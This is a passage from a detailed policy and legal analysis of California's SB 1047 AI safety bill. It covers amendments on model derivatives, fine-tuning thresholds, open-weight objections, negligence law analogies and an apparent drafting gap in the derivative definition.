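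The July text accordingly limited three of the first developer's duties to derivatives it controlled: protecting them against theft and unsafe modification, being able to shut them down, and reporting safety incidents that affected them. (Wiener had already limited the reporting duty this way on June 5.) The duties to test for the risks of derivatives and to put reasonable safeguards in place had no such limit, and neither did the ban on releasing a model whose derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. The first developer therefore had to fulfill most of its duties for derivatives outside its control before it published the weights.

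### Copies, combinations and who counts as a developer

The committee also closed the loophole for a developer's own copies. The new text listed unmodified copies among covered model derivatives and made the developer responsible for both covered models and their derivatives, so even on the most literal reading, a developer could no longer escape responsibility for a model by copying it.

Foster's case of a safe model combined with an unsafe one took longer to address. On June 5, Wiener changed the comparison that decided whether a capability was hazardous. The test had been how much harder an attack would be without access to any covered model. It became how much harder the attack would be without the covered models that *didn't* qualify for the limited duty exemption, so the comparison now assumed that the attacker could still use models known to be safe. Two weeks later the committee dropped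 the term "hazardous capability" from the main definitions, along with the comparison. The July 3 text then dealt with Foster's case directly by adding the exclusion for models combined with other software. That exclusion would have protected Developer A, whose model only translated documents for the attacker.

The last major change was to the definition of "developer." The old definition covered anyone who owned or was responsible for a model, with exceptions that included computing clusters and people who build applications on others' models. The committee's staff thought the exceptions created loopholes. They asked whether OpenAI would stop being a developer if it bought a computing cluster and used it only to train its next model. Their replacement defined a developer as a person who performed the initial training of a covered model, either by training a model with enough computing power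 or by fine-tuning an existing covered model with enough computing power.

On June 5, Wiener had already limited the duty to report safety incidents to developers of nonderivative models. Under the new definition, a fine-tuner below the threshold wasn't a developer, so it had none of the bill's developer duties.

Owning a model no longer made a company its developer either. If a company bought another company's model, including the weights, it would have had full control of the model, but the seller, not the buyer, would still have been its developer. The staff said they wanted the definition to cover people in a position to comply, but in this case it would have left out the buyer.

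Fine-tuning services raised a similar difficulty. Below the threshold, the altered copy was a derivative that the first developer controlled, so all of that developer's duties applied. Above the threshold, the text was unclear about whether the customer, who chose the data, or the first developer, whose machines did the work, had "performed" the training. A lot of money could have depended on the answer, because the maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The bill also didn't specify whether that cost included the original training or only the fine-tuning. For $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of fine-tuning on a model that took $10^{27}$ FLOP to train, at $100 million per $10^{26}$ FLOP, the maximum would be $4 million if only the fine-tuning counted and $104 million if the original training counted too.

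The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noticed another gap in the July text. The bill banned commercial and public use of unreasonably risky models but didn't mention private use, so it was unclear what a company could do with such a model in-house. A fine-tuner that crossed the threshold for its own research would have faced the same uncertainty.

The summer's amendments narrowed first developers' duties for copies they didn't control, but also removed two ways of escaping responsibility for derivatives. The privacy committee abolished the limited duty exemption because it saw little sense in excusing some models from a law that assumed all models of that size were risky. The narrow definition of a foreseeable risk was removed at the same time. A July 3 amendment then added a clause voiding contracts that shifted liability onto a model's users.

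## The open-source objection and the replies to it

After the summer's amendments, a first developer that wanted to publish a model's weights still had to consider what other people might turn the model into. People who publish, use or invest in open-weight models objected mainly to that duty. They argued that a first developer can't foresee every modification, can't prevent or undo one after release, and shouldn't be held responsible for somebody else's wrongdoing. They predicted that the duty would lead developers to stop publishing weights.

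One of these claims can be true while another is false. A developer may foresee a modification but have no way of stopping it, and companies might stop publishing weights even if the law treated them fairly.

### Foreseeing what others will do

Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, wrote that no developer can predict every possible use of its model, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs." The bill was unlikely to affect budding coders, since it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and very large fine-tuning runs. Li also had a stake in the outcome. According to The Deep View, a newsletter, she had recently built a startup worth $1 billion with money from investors that included Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's main opponents.

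The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched, had made the point more precisely in the spring. Its *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* criticized the clause that counted a model as hazardous if outside experts could make it hazardous. The group argued that fine-tuning "could introduce almost anything," so almost no model would pass. This was a fair reading of the draft, which set no limit on how much the experts could add.

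Once the limit was in place, critics concentrated on testing. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) objected to requiring developers to name in advance the tests and results that would give reasonable assurance about a model's derivatives. EleutherAI trains and publishes open models, and Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing them. Meta, which publishes the Llama models, complained in June that no benchmarks existed for the tests the bill called for, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, made a similar complaint in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024).

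Supporters replied that the bill didn't require anyone to predict every use. Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, described the duty as testing for a handful of extremely hazardous capabilities and taking reasonable steps to "mitigate (not eliminate)" the risk. Employees of the leading AI companies called it "feasible and appropriate" to test whether the most powerful models can cause severe harm, in a joint statement that appears in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

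The reply works well for the modifications that matter most. In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact sequence of events. A company that trains a model to refuse questions about nerve agents and then publishes the weights can be sure somebody will try to train the refusals away, and it can cheaply test whether that works.

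The reply is much weaker for large modifications. Ben Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, which released the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion. In *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, Brooks (2024) pointed out that a developer would have to consider what "sophisticated bad actors" could do with up to $10 million of modification, the limit introduced by the August amendments. No realistic set of tests covers every dataset they might choose. Brooks overstated the duty by calling it a guarantee, because the bill by then required only reasonable care. A developer could have argued that reasonable care doesn't include anticipating a secret $9 million weapons project, but it would have had to do so in court, after a catastrophe.

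In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who also runs a fund that starts AI companies, worried that a developer could take sincere precautions, only for a jury to find them unreasonable years later, when opinions about AI had changed. Every business subject to negligence law runs some risk of this kind. The risk is greater for AI developers because they lack the kind of established practices that generations of testing have produced for bridges and drugs, which a jury can use as a standard.

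### Preventing or undoing a modification

According to Brooks, people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in one month, and no company could recall files from that many computers. He was right about the technology, but some of his complaints about the bill were stronger than others.

He objected first to the duty to protect a model against misuse and unsafe modification. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* reproduces the August text, which limited that duty to derivatives "controlled by the developer." Ng had quoted the same provision a few weeks earlier, with an ellipsis where those words appear in the August text.

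Brooks had a better argument about attribution. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care that, as far as reasonably possible, people could trace the actions of a model and its derivatives back to the model. This duty had no exception for copies outside the developer's control. Brooks compared it to making a paper company monitor what its customers write. But paper makers have used watermarks for centuries, and a watermark identifies the mill without anyone reading the letter. A developer could try something similar with a model's output, though whoever holds the weights may be able to train the mark away. Much would therefore have depended on how "reasonably possible" was interpreted.

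Li and Lofgren both warned about a "kill switch" that would let a developer disable models that other people had built their businesses on. Wiener (2024) had already answered, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that the shutdown duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same correction in his open letter *Dear Fei-Fei*. Customers who reached a model through its developer's servers did face the risk Li described, but the bill didn't create it, since a company can always switch off its own service.

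The broader reply was that a developer decides whether to release a model, even though it can't undo the release. Bengio (2024) made this argument in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, a response to Li that Wiener's office helped arrange. He described an open-source model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. Its license prohibited this, but the developer could no longer do anything about it. Bengio, who calls himself a lifelong supporter of open source, argued that such cases are why the law should require care before release. Wiener took the same view, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) summarized his aim as encouraging developers to reduce risks "upstream."

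This reply uses the objection's own premise against it. If a developer could recall a dangerous model, it might reasonably publish first and fix problems later. Because it can't, safety depends on what it does before release.

The AI Alliance proposed instead to limit developers' obligations to cases where they have control. Suppose two companies train equally dangerous models. One keeps the weights on its servers and sells access, so it controls every copy and has to maintain safeguards on all of them. The other publishes its weights and then controls only the copies it kept. Under the Alliance's rule, the second company would have no duty concerning the copies most likely to cause harm, because it gave up control of them. Exempting every modified copy would have had nearly the same effect, since anyone who wanted to misuse the model would start by modifying it.

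The argument has more force against laws that require a developer to act after release. In June 2026, GitHub, the code-sharing service, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs in opposing part of another California bill, SB 1000. That part would have required developers to revoke the licenses of downstream users who failed to meet certain obligations. Open-source licenses are normally perpetual and irrevocable, so a developer that had already published a model under one couldn't comply. By contrast, a developer could have met SB 1047's release duties while it still had the only copy of the model.

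### Answering for somebody else's crime

A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce put the moral objection most directly. In a May 2024 letter, the coalition wrote that liability "should rest with the user who intended to do harm" (SIIA, 2024). SIIA, a software industry association, signed and published the letter. The associations' members include companies that the bill would have regulated.

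Most critics made the point with an analogy. Ng's is the best known. In *Blenders versus bombs, or why California's proposed AI law is bad for everyone*, he distinguished between a technology, such as an electric motor, and its applications, which range from blenders and dialysis machines to guided bombs. He argued that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful, so legislators should regulate applications. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face gave the example of a word processor used to type a ransom note. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* gave the example of a truck, which a terrorist can fill with fertilizer and diesel fuel.

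Wiener replied that he had rejected automatic liability when he wrote the bill. A developer that took reasonable steps would have complied even if somebody later used its model in an attack. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* added that AI developers already have a duty of reasonable care under ordinary tort law, which lets injured people sue. SB 1047 differed from the law in Ng's motor example, which would make manufacturers liable for any harmful use.

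The analogies also differ from the bill's central case in how much the tool contributes. A word processor adds nothing to the threat in a ransom note, and a motor is the one part of a guided bomb that anyone can buy. A model that only translates an attacker's emails is like the motor, but one that works out how to make a pathogen more contagious is closer to the bomb's guidance system, which few people think should be sold to anyone who asks. The critics assumed that future models would resemble motors, while the supporters assumed that some would resemble guidance systems. Neither side could prove its assumption in 2024, which is a reason to test the models.

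### What courts do with motors, trucks and bulldozers

Existing law generally wouldn't hold Ng's motor maker liable for a blender built with a sound motor. Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, the supplier of a component is liable only if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier played a substantial part in building it into the finished product and this caused the product's defect.

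Courts have considered something like the truck case. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the company they said had made the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court ruled against them because the bombers' crime was unforeseeable, independent of the company's actions and sufficient by itself to cause the injuries.

Critics could also have cited *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a New York case about a plastic-molding machine that the manufacturer had fitted with a safety gate. The factory that bought the machine cut a hole in the gate, and a teenage worker's hand went through it and was injured. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the design because the buyer had substantially modified the product, even though there was evidence that the manufacturer knew what the buyer was doing. Someone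 who fine-tunes away a model's refusals also removes a safety feature that the maker installed.

California law is less favorable to manufacturers. Under its standard jury instruction, a manufacturer escapes liability only if the modification was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. A developer can reasonably foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals. But these rules are part of product liability law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product.

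SB 1047 relied mainly on negligence. A third party's crime often ends a defendant's liability for negligence, as it did in the Oklahoma case. But under section 449 of the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, the crime is no defense if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. *Enabling Torts* (1999), by the legal scholar Robert Rabin, examines a range of such cases, in which one person's carelessness gives another the means or opportunity to do harm.

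Two California Supreme Court decisions show how much an owner's duty to guard against misuse by others depends on how dangerous the property is. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a driver had left her key in a parked car, and a thief took the car and injured somebody. The court held that she had no duty to protect the public from the thief's driving. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, some young men started an unlocked bulldozer at night, couldn't stop it and abandoned it while it was still moving, and it ran into a house. The court held that the owner did have a duty of care, because a runaway bulldozer is extremely dangerous and it was foreseeable that someone would meddle with it.

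A model that could help kill thousands of people is more like the bulldozer than the car. Its developer also publishes it deliberately, whereas the bulldozer's owner only failed to lock it. But unlike leaving a bulldozer unlocked, which benefits nobody, publishing a model may benefit millions of people.

Understanding AI asked whether a company could defend itself under SB 1047 by pointing to such benefits. A model that helps attackers find flaws in software also helps defenders fix them. Negligence law does allow for this. In a famous formula from 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is careless if

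$$B < PL,$$

where $B$ is the burden of a precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. If a precaution only reduces the probability, the reduction takes the place of $P$. Suppose that a month of testing would reduce the chance of a $500 million attack by one percentage point. The testing is worth up to $5 million, so a company that skips it to save $1 million is careless. Withholding the model altogether might prevent the attack too, but $B$ would then include everything that the public loses by not having the model, and that could easily be more than $5 million. With mass casualties in place of property damage, the answer might change again.

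The formula shows why "reasonable care" is a more useful standard for open-weight developers than the July text's "reasonable assurance," which referred to the level of risk and left it unclear whether a model's benefits counted. Courts rarely do this calculation, however, and nobody knows the real probabilities.

#### How much of this was new

Wiener argued that the bill added little liability because anyone could already sue a developer whose carelessness causes harm. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which manages investments in nearly 100 AI companies, disagreed. Its lawyers cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), in which the California Supreme Court barred negligence claims for purely financial losses where a contract already governs the matter. They wrote that most software comes with a contract, so developers' existing liability is limited.

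That is true of customers, but the victims of a nerve agent have no contract with the company whose model helped make it, and their losses aren't purely financial. The argument is stronger for some victims of a cyberattack. In a 2019 decision about a gas leak near Los Angeles, the same court held that local businesses couldn't sue in negligence for lost income alone. Companies that lost only sales in a blackout caused by a cyberattack probably couldn't either.

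Andreessen Horowitz was also right that the penalties, audits and court-ordered shutdowns were new. Developers already had a duty to take care, but the state had not previously had the power to enforce it before anyone was hurt.

Jess Miers, a law professor who used to work for Chamber of Progress, argued in *SB 1047: California's Recipe For AI Stagnation* that holding developers responsible for derivative models contradicts long-standing principles about online platforms. The main one is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress passed it because courts had begun to hold online services liable under ordinary law, according to Sherwood News. Section 230 is therefore an exception to tort law that legislators made for one industry. They could make another for AI, but Section 230 doesn't show that developers are entitled to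 one.

### Complaints about text that had changed

The bill went through so many versions that critics often attacked provisions lawmakers had already removed, and some attacked provisions that had never existed. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes a letter from startups, organized by the startup investor Y Combinator, which warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The California Chamber of Commerce's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* repeated old objections in August.

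| Objection | Who made it | What the bill provided at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse | Y Combinator's startups, June | Perjury required a knowingly false statement to the state |
| Anyone who modifies a covered model falls under the law | Andreessen Horowitz, August 2 | Only people who trained or fine-tuned above a threshold were developers |
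| Three existing models already exceed the threshold | Andreessen Horowitz, August 2 | The threshold it cited applied to fine-tuning; a newly trained model needed more than three times as much compute |
| Developers must make a "positive safety determination" before training | CalChamber, August; Miers, September | Wiener renamed this in April, and a committee abolished it in June |
| A kill switch would reach downloaded models | Li and Lofgren, August | The June amendments excluded downloaded copies, though Andreessen Horowitz disputed the wording |
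| Developers must certify compliance under penalty of perjury | Ng, summer | Correct until the August amendments |
| "Reasonable assurance" has no clear meaning | Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, August 8 | Correct until "reasonable care" replaced it later that month |
| Google's BERT is a covered model | Miers, September | BERT is a language model from 2018, far below the threshold |

The Chamber had less excuse than most for complaining about the safety determination, because its own coalition had discussed the replacement in a May letter.

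Supporters also made mistakes. Wiener told Y Combinator on July 1 that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. The bill at the time allowed suits in more cases. According to Mowshowitz, it did not require actual harm or imminent danger for civil penalties until August. An essay in favor of the bill, *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II*, said Meta would not be responsible for versions of Llama that other people ran. Meta would not have had to shut those versions down, but its duty to take care before release would have covered them.

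The four claims are therefore only partly valid as objections to the actual bill. Its critics had good reason to worry about large modifications, attribution and the vagueness of the standard, but not to tell students and small startups that the bill would regulate them.

### Would companies have stopped publishing weights?

Lofgren predicted that developers' "natural response" would be to stop releasing open-source models, and Brooks expected that few, if any, would continue. Meta argued that liability for things it couldn't prevent would discourage open releases, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a political newsletter. Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* quotes researchers from the University of California and more than 20 other institutions who feared their work would suffer because they depend on models that companies give away.

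Understanding AI gave the most careful account of how this might happen. Under the July text, Meta would have needed reasonable assurance that Llama posed no unreasonable risk even after somebody had fine-tuned its refusals away. Its lawyers couldn't know how a court would interpret that requirement, and the possible penalties ran to millions of dollars. Corporate lawyers tend to recommend the safe course, which was to keep the weights private. On this account, a company might withhold a harmless model because it wasn't sure it could prove the model was harmless. Exaggerated claims about the bill could have had the same effect, if boards believed them.

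The question would have become practical quite soon. Meta's largest model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the compute used for AI models was growing 4.1 times a year. At that rate, Meta's largest model would have reached the bill's threshold after

$$\frac{\ln\left(10^{26} / (3.8 \times 10^{25})\right)}{\ln 4.1} \approx 0.69 \text{ years},$$

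or about eight months. If $10^{26}$ FLOP cost only $70 million, the cost test would have delayed this to about eleven months. Understanding AI also considered the opposite possibility, that models would become so efficient that companies never needed to spend $100 million on one. The bill would then have affected almost nobody.

The evidence for the prediction was thin. Lofgren cited one example, Meta's decision in July 2024 not to release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union. That decision shows that Meta will withhold a product from a market because of regulation, but not that it would stop publishing weights everywhere. Withholding a model from California alone would have been harder to justify commercially. Neither Lofgren nor Brooks named a developer that had decided to keep a particular model private because of SB 1047. Most of the companies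 that issued warnings stood to gain if legislators believed them, and a company can threaten to leave a market without meaning it.

Supporters disagreed about how to answer. Wiener denied that the bill would "stifle the power of open source." *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real* took the danger to open source seriously, because its author thinks open models limit the power of the largest companies, but judged the bill's conditions reasonable. Mowshowitz accepted that some releases might not happen, telling Understanding AI, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped."

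His answer is right if the law would have stopped only dangerous releases. A developer that can't find reasonable safeguards for a model that could cause mass deaths should keep it private, and a law that never prevented such a release would be pointless. But the critics feared that the law would also stop the release of safe models whose developers couldn't cheaply prove they were safe. The number of such models would have depended on the quality of the available tests and on how strictly courts read the standard.

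Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so no developer had to decide whether to keep publishing weights under it. A fair test of the prediction would have needed developers above the threshold that had published weights before the law and then faced that decision. It would also have had to rule out other motives, since a company may stop publishing weights simply because its models have become too expensive to give away.

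## August 2024: the ten-million-dollar threshold and the final text

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved SB 1047 with amendments on August 15, 2024, by a vote of 11 to 3, according to FastDemocracy. Many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, an AI company that had offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it. The amendments set a dollar threshold for fine-tuners, relaxed the standard of care, and required a closer link between a developer's conduct and a catastrophe. They also seem to have left a gap in the definition of a derivative.

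### A floor under the fine-tuning threshold

In the July text, a fine-tuner became a developer by using $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a threshold that a regulator could later have changed, with no minimum. The August amendments added a second condition, that the computing power cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices when the fine-tuning began. A fine-tuner was a developer, with a developer's duties, only if it met both conditions.

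The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the ten-million-dollar threshold permanent. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its job of revising the thresholds to the Government Operations Agency, which could have changed only the amounts of compute.

Only the cost of computing power counted toward the $10 million, not spending on salaries or data. Developers had to use market prices, so a university with donated chips would have calculated the cost the same way as a startup that rented them. Kilpatrick's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047* (2024), a law firm's overview, warned that exact costs might be hard to work out, but the bill required only a reasonable assessment.

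Another amendment dealt with models fine-tuned by several people in succession. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had, so if the threshold had applied to the combined total, later users could not have been sure whether they had reached it. Under the final text, a person became a developer only if their own fine-tuning met the full threshold.

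Calvin expected common law to stop people from splitting up a large run to stay below the threshold. The bill addressed this more directly by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert," so five companies that planned five runs together would have counted as one fine-tuner. If five strangers had each independently added $10^{25}$ FLOP to a model, none of them would have become a developer, even though the total was $5 \times 10^{25}$. But the definition of a covered model didn't require one person to do all the fine-tuning, so the model produced by the last run might have been a new covered model without a developer.

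### What ten million dollars would have bought

At $100 million per $10^{26}$ FLOP, the price that the bill's two thresholds for original models imply, $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP costs $30 million. Anyone who reached the compute threshold would therefore have spent three times the dollar threshold already, and the new condition would have made no difference at first. If $P$ is the price of $10^{26}$ FLOP in millions of dollars, the dollar threshold decides the matter only when

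$$0.3P < 10, \quad \text{or} \quad P < 33.3.$$

The price of computing had to fall by two-thirds. The last column below compares the threshold with the smallest original model that the bill would have covered at the same prices.

| Price of $10^{26}$ FLOP | Cost of $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | Compute that $10 million buys | Fine-tuner becomes a developer at about | Share of the smallest covered original |
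|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $30 million | $1 \times 10^{25}$ | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 30% |
| $70 million | $21 million | $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 21% |
| $33.3 million | $10 million | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 10% |
| $20 million | $6 million | $5 \times 10^{25}$ | $5 \times 10^{25}$ | 10% |
| $10 million | $3 million | $1 \times 10^{26}$ | $1 \times 10^{26}$ | 10% |

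Mowshowitz presumed that prices would pass the crossover by January 2027. If prices fell 30 percent a year, they would have taken about two years to get there from Clark's estimate of $70 million in 2024, or about three years from $100 million.

After the crossover, both dollar tests are decisive, so the share stays at 10 percent, the ratio of $10 million to $100 million. The privacy committee had replaced a percentage with a fixed number in June, but falling prices would in effect have restored a percentage threshold for the smallest covered models. A company that fine-tuned a $1 billion model would still have become its developer after spending another 1 percent of that amount.

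The overview listed the dollar threshold among its protections for open source. The threshold protected people who fine-tune open models, but not the companies that publish them. In time it would have made those companies' position worse, because the original developer stayed responsible for any fine-tuning that cost less than the threshold. The bill measured the cost of an original model at the start of its training, so a model that cost $101 million in 2025 would have remained covered however cheap computing became. Once $10^{26}$ FLOP cost less than $10 million, someone else could have doubled that model's total compute without becoming a developer under the bill.

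Brooks had complained that developers would have to consider up to $10 million of modification by bad actors. At 2024 prices, that figure was too low. The compute threshold still determined when responsibility shifted, so the first developer remained responsible for fine-tuning runs costing up to about $30 million.

MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported Mozilla's argument that the $10 million category could cover many small open-source developers. This is hard to believe, because $10 million would have bought enough compute in 2024 to train a model with a trillion weights on about 1.7 trillion tokens. Even that run would have used only a third of the compute needed to reach the compute threshold. The agency could have lowered that threshold to the amount of compute $10 million would buy, but a fine-tuner would still have had to spend $10 million to be covered.

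### Reasonable care

The July text had required "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk, but the August text required developers to take reasonable care instead. Calvin's overview explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. Mowshowitz considered reasonable care a more relaxed standard.

The final text listed four things for a court to consider in judging a developer's care, none of them conclusive:

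- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously it investigated, documented and managed the risks of critical harm.

The comparison with other developers partly addresses Ng's worry that juries would judge past precautions by later opinions. A company could have defended itself by showing that its tests matched those of its competitors. But this comparison is harder for a company that publishes weights if most of its competitors don't, because their protocols might rely on monitoring accounts and banning suspicious customers, which is impossible with downloaded copies. A court would have had to decide whether a protocol without those measures was inferior, or whether it only had to match competitors on measures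 available to an open-weight developer, such as testing. The bill gave no guidance on this.

### Causing or materially enabling a harm

Lawmakers also changed "enabled" to "materially enabled" and required a causal link to the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model, not only to the model. "Storage" probably refers to theft, since a company that guards its weights badly may enable an attack without releasing them.

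Mowshowitz took "materially" to mean that the contribution had to be significant and had to have made a difference to the outcome. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which supporters of the bill circulated, predicted that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. In Calvin's example, a bad actor modifies a safe model until it is highly dangerous. The original developer isn't responsible if the bad actor could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

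This brought much of Foster's marginal test into the bill. The first developer could have argued that its release made no material difference to a stranger who trained the model with another $10^{27}$ FLOP, but it could not have argued the same about someone who cheaply removed a dangerous model's refusals. The test also applied before any harm occurred, because the bill banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of materially enabling harm.

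Foster's test would have let one dangerous release excuse all the later ones. The final text fixed this for information. It excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find, but only if it was available from "sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative." If two companies' models both explained how to make a nerve agent, neither company could have used the other's model as an excuse. The August amendments also added the reference to an ordinary person. Calvin explained that the exclusion wouldn't cover a model that synthesized obscure virology papers into a plan for a bioweapon, even if an expert could have done the same with those papers.

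But smaller models did count as public sources under the exclusion. If anyone could have gotten the recipe for the nerve agent from an open-weight model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a covered model that provided the same recipe would not have caused a critical harm. The exclusion would have covered more information as models below the threshold improved.

The bill had no similar rule for models that do more than supply information, such as breaking into a power company's network themselves. The developer of such a model could have argued that the attacker would otherwise have used a competitor's model. California's standard jury instruction on causation gives this argument some support, since conduct is generally not a substantial factor in a harm that would have happened without it. A court might still have been reluctant to let each of several careless companies escape liability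 by pointing to the others.

### Four kinds of fine-tuning run

Fine-tuning runs fall into four groups by compute and cost. The examples below use a published covered model and two prices, because a run above $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP can cost less than $10 million only after prices have fallen.

| | Example | Apparent intention | Literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, more than $10 million | $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for $40 million | New covered model; the fine-tuner is its developer | The same |
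| Less than $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, more than $10 million | $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for $20 million | Derivative; the first developer's duties apply | The same |
| At least $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, $10 million or less | $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for $8 million, after prices fall | Derivative; the first developer's duties apply | Neither a new covered model nor a derivative |
| Less than $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, $10 million or less | $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP for $300 | Derivative; the first developer's duties apply | Neither a new covered model nor a derivative |

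The literal reading comes from section 22602(f)(3) of the California Legislature's final text. Under that clause, a fine-tuned copy is a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, "the cost of which, as reasonably assessed by the developer, exceeds ten million dollars." A $300 run doesn't meet the cost condition. Nearly all fine-tuning, including most removal of refusals, is in the bottom row of the table.

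This looks like a mistake in logic. Let $A$ mean that a run used enough compute and $B$ that it cost enough. A new covered model requires both $A$ and $B$. Every other run should then produce a derivative, and the correct description of every other run is

$$\text{not } (A \text{ and } B) = (\text{not } A) \text{ or } (\text{not } B).$$

The bill has "(not $A$) and $B$" instead. The drafters negated the compute condition from the definition of a covered model but left the cost condition unchanged.

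The clause contains other signs of copying. It relies on the developer's assessment of what the fine-tuning cost, but a fine-tuner below the threshold isn't a developer, and the first developer cannot know what a stranger spent. The inflation adjustment also applies only to dollar amounts in the definition of a covered model, so the $10 million in the definition of a derivative would have stayed the same while those amounts rose.

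The error probably dates from August. Foley & Lardner's summary of the July text gives only a compute limit for fine-tuned derivatives.

Law firms described the final definition quite differently. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) repeated the clause with its cost condition but didn't comment on the consequences. Covington wrote on its blog, Inside Global Tech, that a fine-tuned derivative needed *at least* $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, an amount that turns it into a new covered model. Kilpatrick left fine-tuned copies out of the definition. Pillsbury (2024) included any fine-tuned covered model, and Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) included all copies, modified or not.

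The bill's supporters took the broad view. Their section-by-section summary defined a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model. Mowshowitz wrote that fine-tunes below the threshold were the original developer's responsibility, and Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, gave a similar account. The trade publication Campus Technology, in *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), reported that models fine-tuned for less than $10 million were exempt from the bill. That matches the literal reading, but it may have been a loose way of saying that the fine-tuner was exempt. None of these accounts mentions the gap, and it may have gone unnoticed until the veto.

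#### Would a court have read it literally?

A court would have had good reasons not to, because legislators don't usually write a category that will end up empty. Once computing became three times cheaper, no run within $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could have cost more than $10 million, so the clause on fine-tuned derivatives would have covered nothing unless the agency raised the compute figure.

The literal reading also makes the method of modification matter for no good reason. People can remove a model's refusals by editing its weights directly, without training it on more data. The bill's definition of fine-tuning doesn't cover such edits, so the edited copy would have been a derivative whatever the edit cost, while a copy with the same refusals removed by $300 of fine-tuning would not have been.

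If a cheaply fine-tuned copy of a covered model was neither a covered model nor a derivative, even large fine-tuners could have avoided the $10 million threshold by starting from one. The bill defined fine-tuning as further training of a covered model or a derivative. A company that downloaded a copy somebody else had fine-tuned for $300, then trained it with another $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at a cost of $40 million, would therefore not have fine-tuned anything in the bill's sense and would not have been a developer.

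California courts sometimes correct this kind of error. In *People v. Skinner* (1985), the state's Supreme Court read "and" as "or" in a legal test for insanity, because a literal reading would have made a drastic change that voters probably hadn't intended. SB 1047's instruction to interpret it liberally would also have supported a correction. The case for correction seems stronger than the case against it, although a developer could reasonably have argued that the correction in *Skinner* helped a criminal defendant, whereas this one would have exposed companies to penalties that the words of the statute didn't impose.

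A court might not have needed to correct anything. The bill had a separate category for copies "combined with other software," with no cost condition, and fine-tuned copies might have fallen under it because every model needs some software to run. A fine-tuned copy might also have counted as a covered model in its own right, since more than $10^{26}$ FLOP of training went into it. Both readings are rather broad, because the first would make the clause on fine-tuned copies pointless and the second would make the fine-tuning threshold pointless.

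#### Whether the gap mattered

The gap would probably have made little difference for an open-weight release, because the bill defined a critical harm as one that a covered model *or* a derivative had caused or materially enabled. If a $300 fine-tune turned a published covered model into a useful tool for attacking power grids, the original model would have supplied almost all of the ability. It would therefore have materially enabled the attack, and it would still have been a covered model however the copy was classified.

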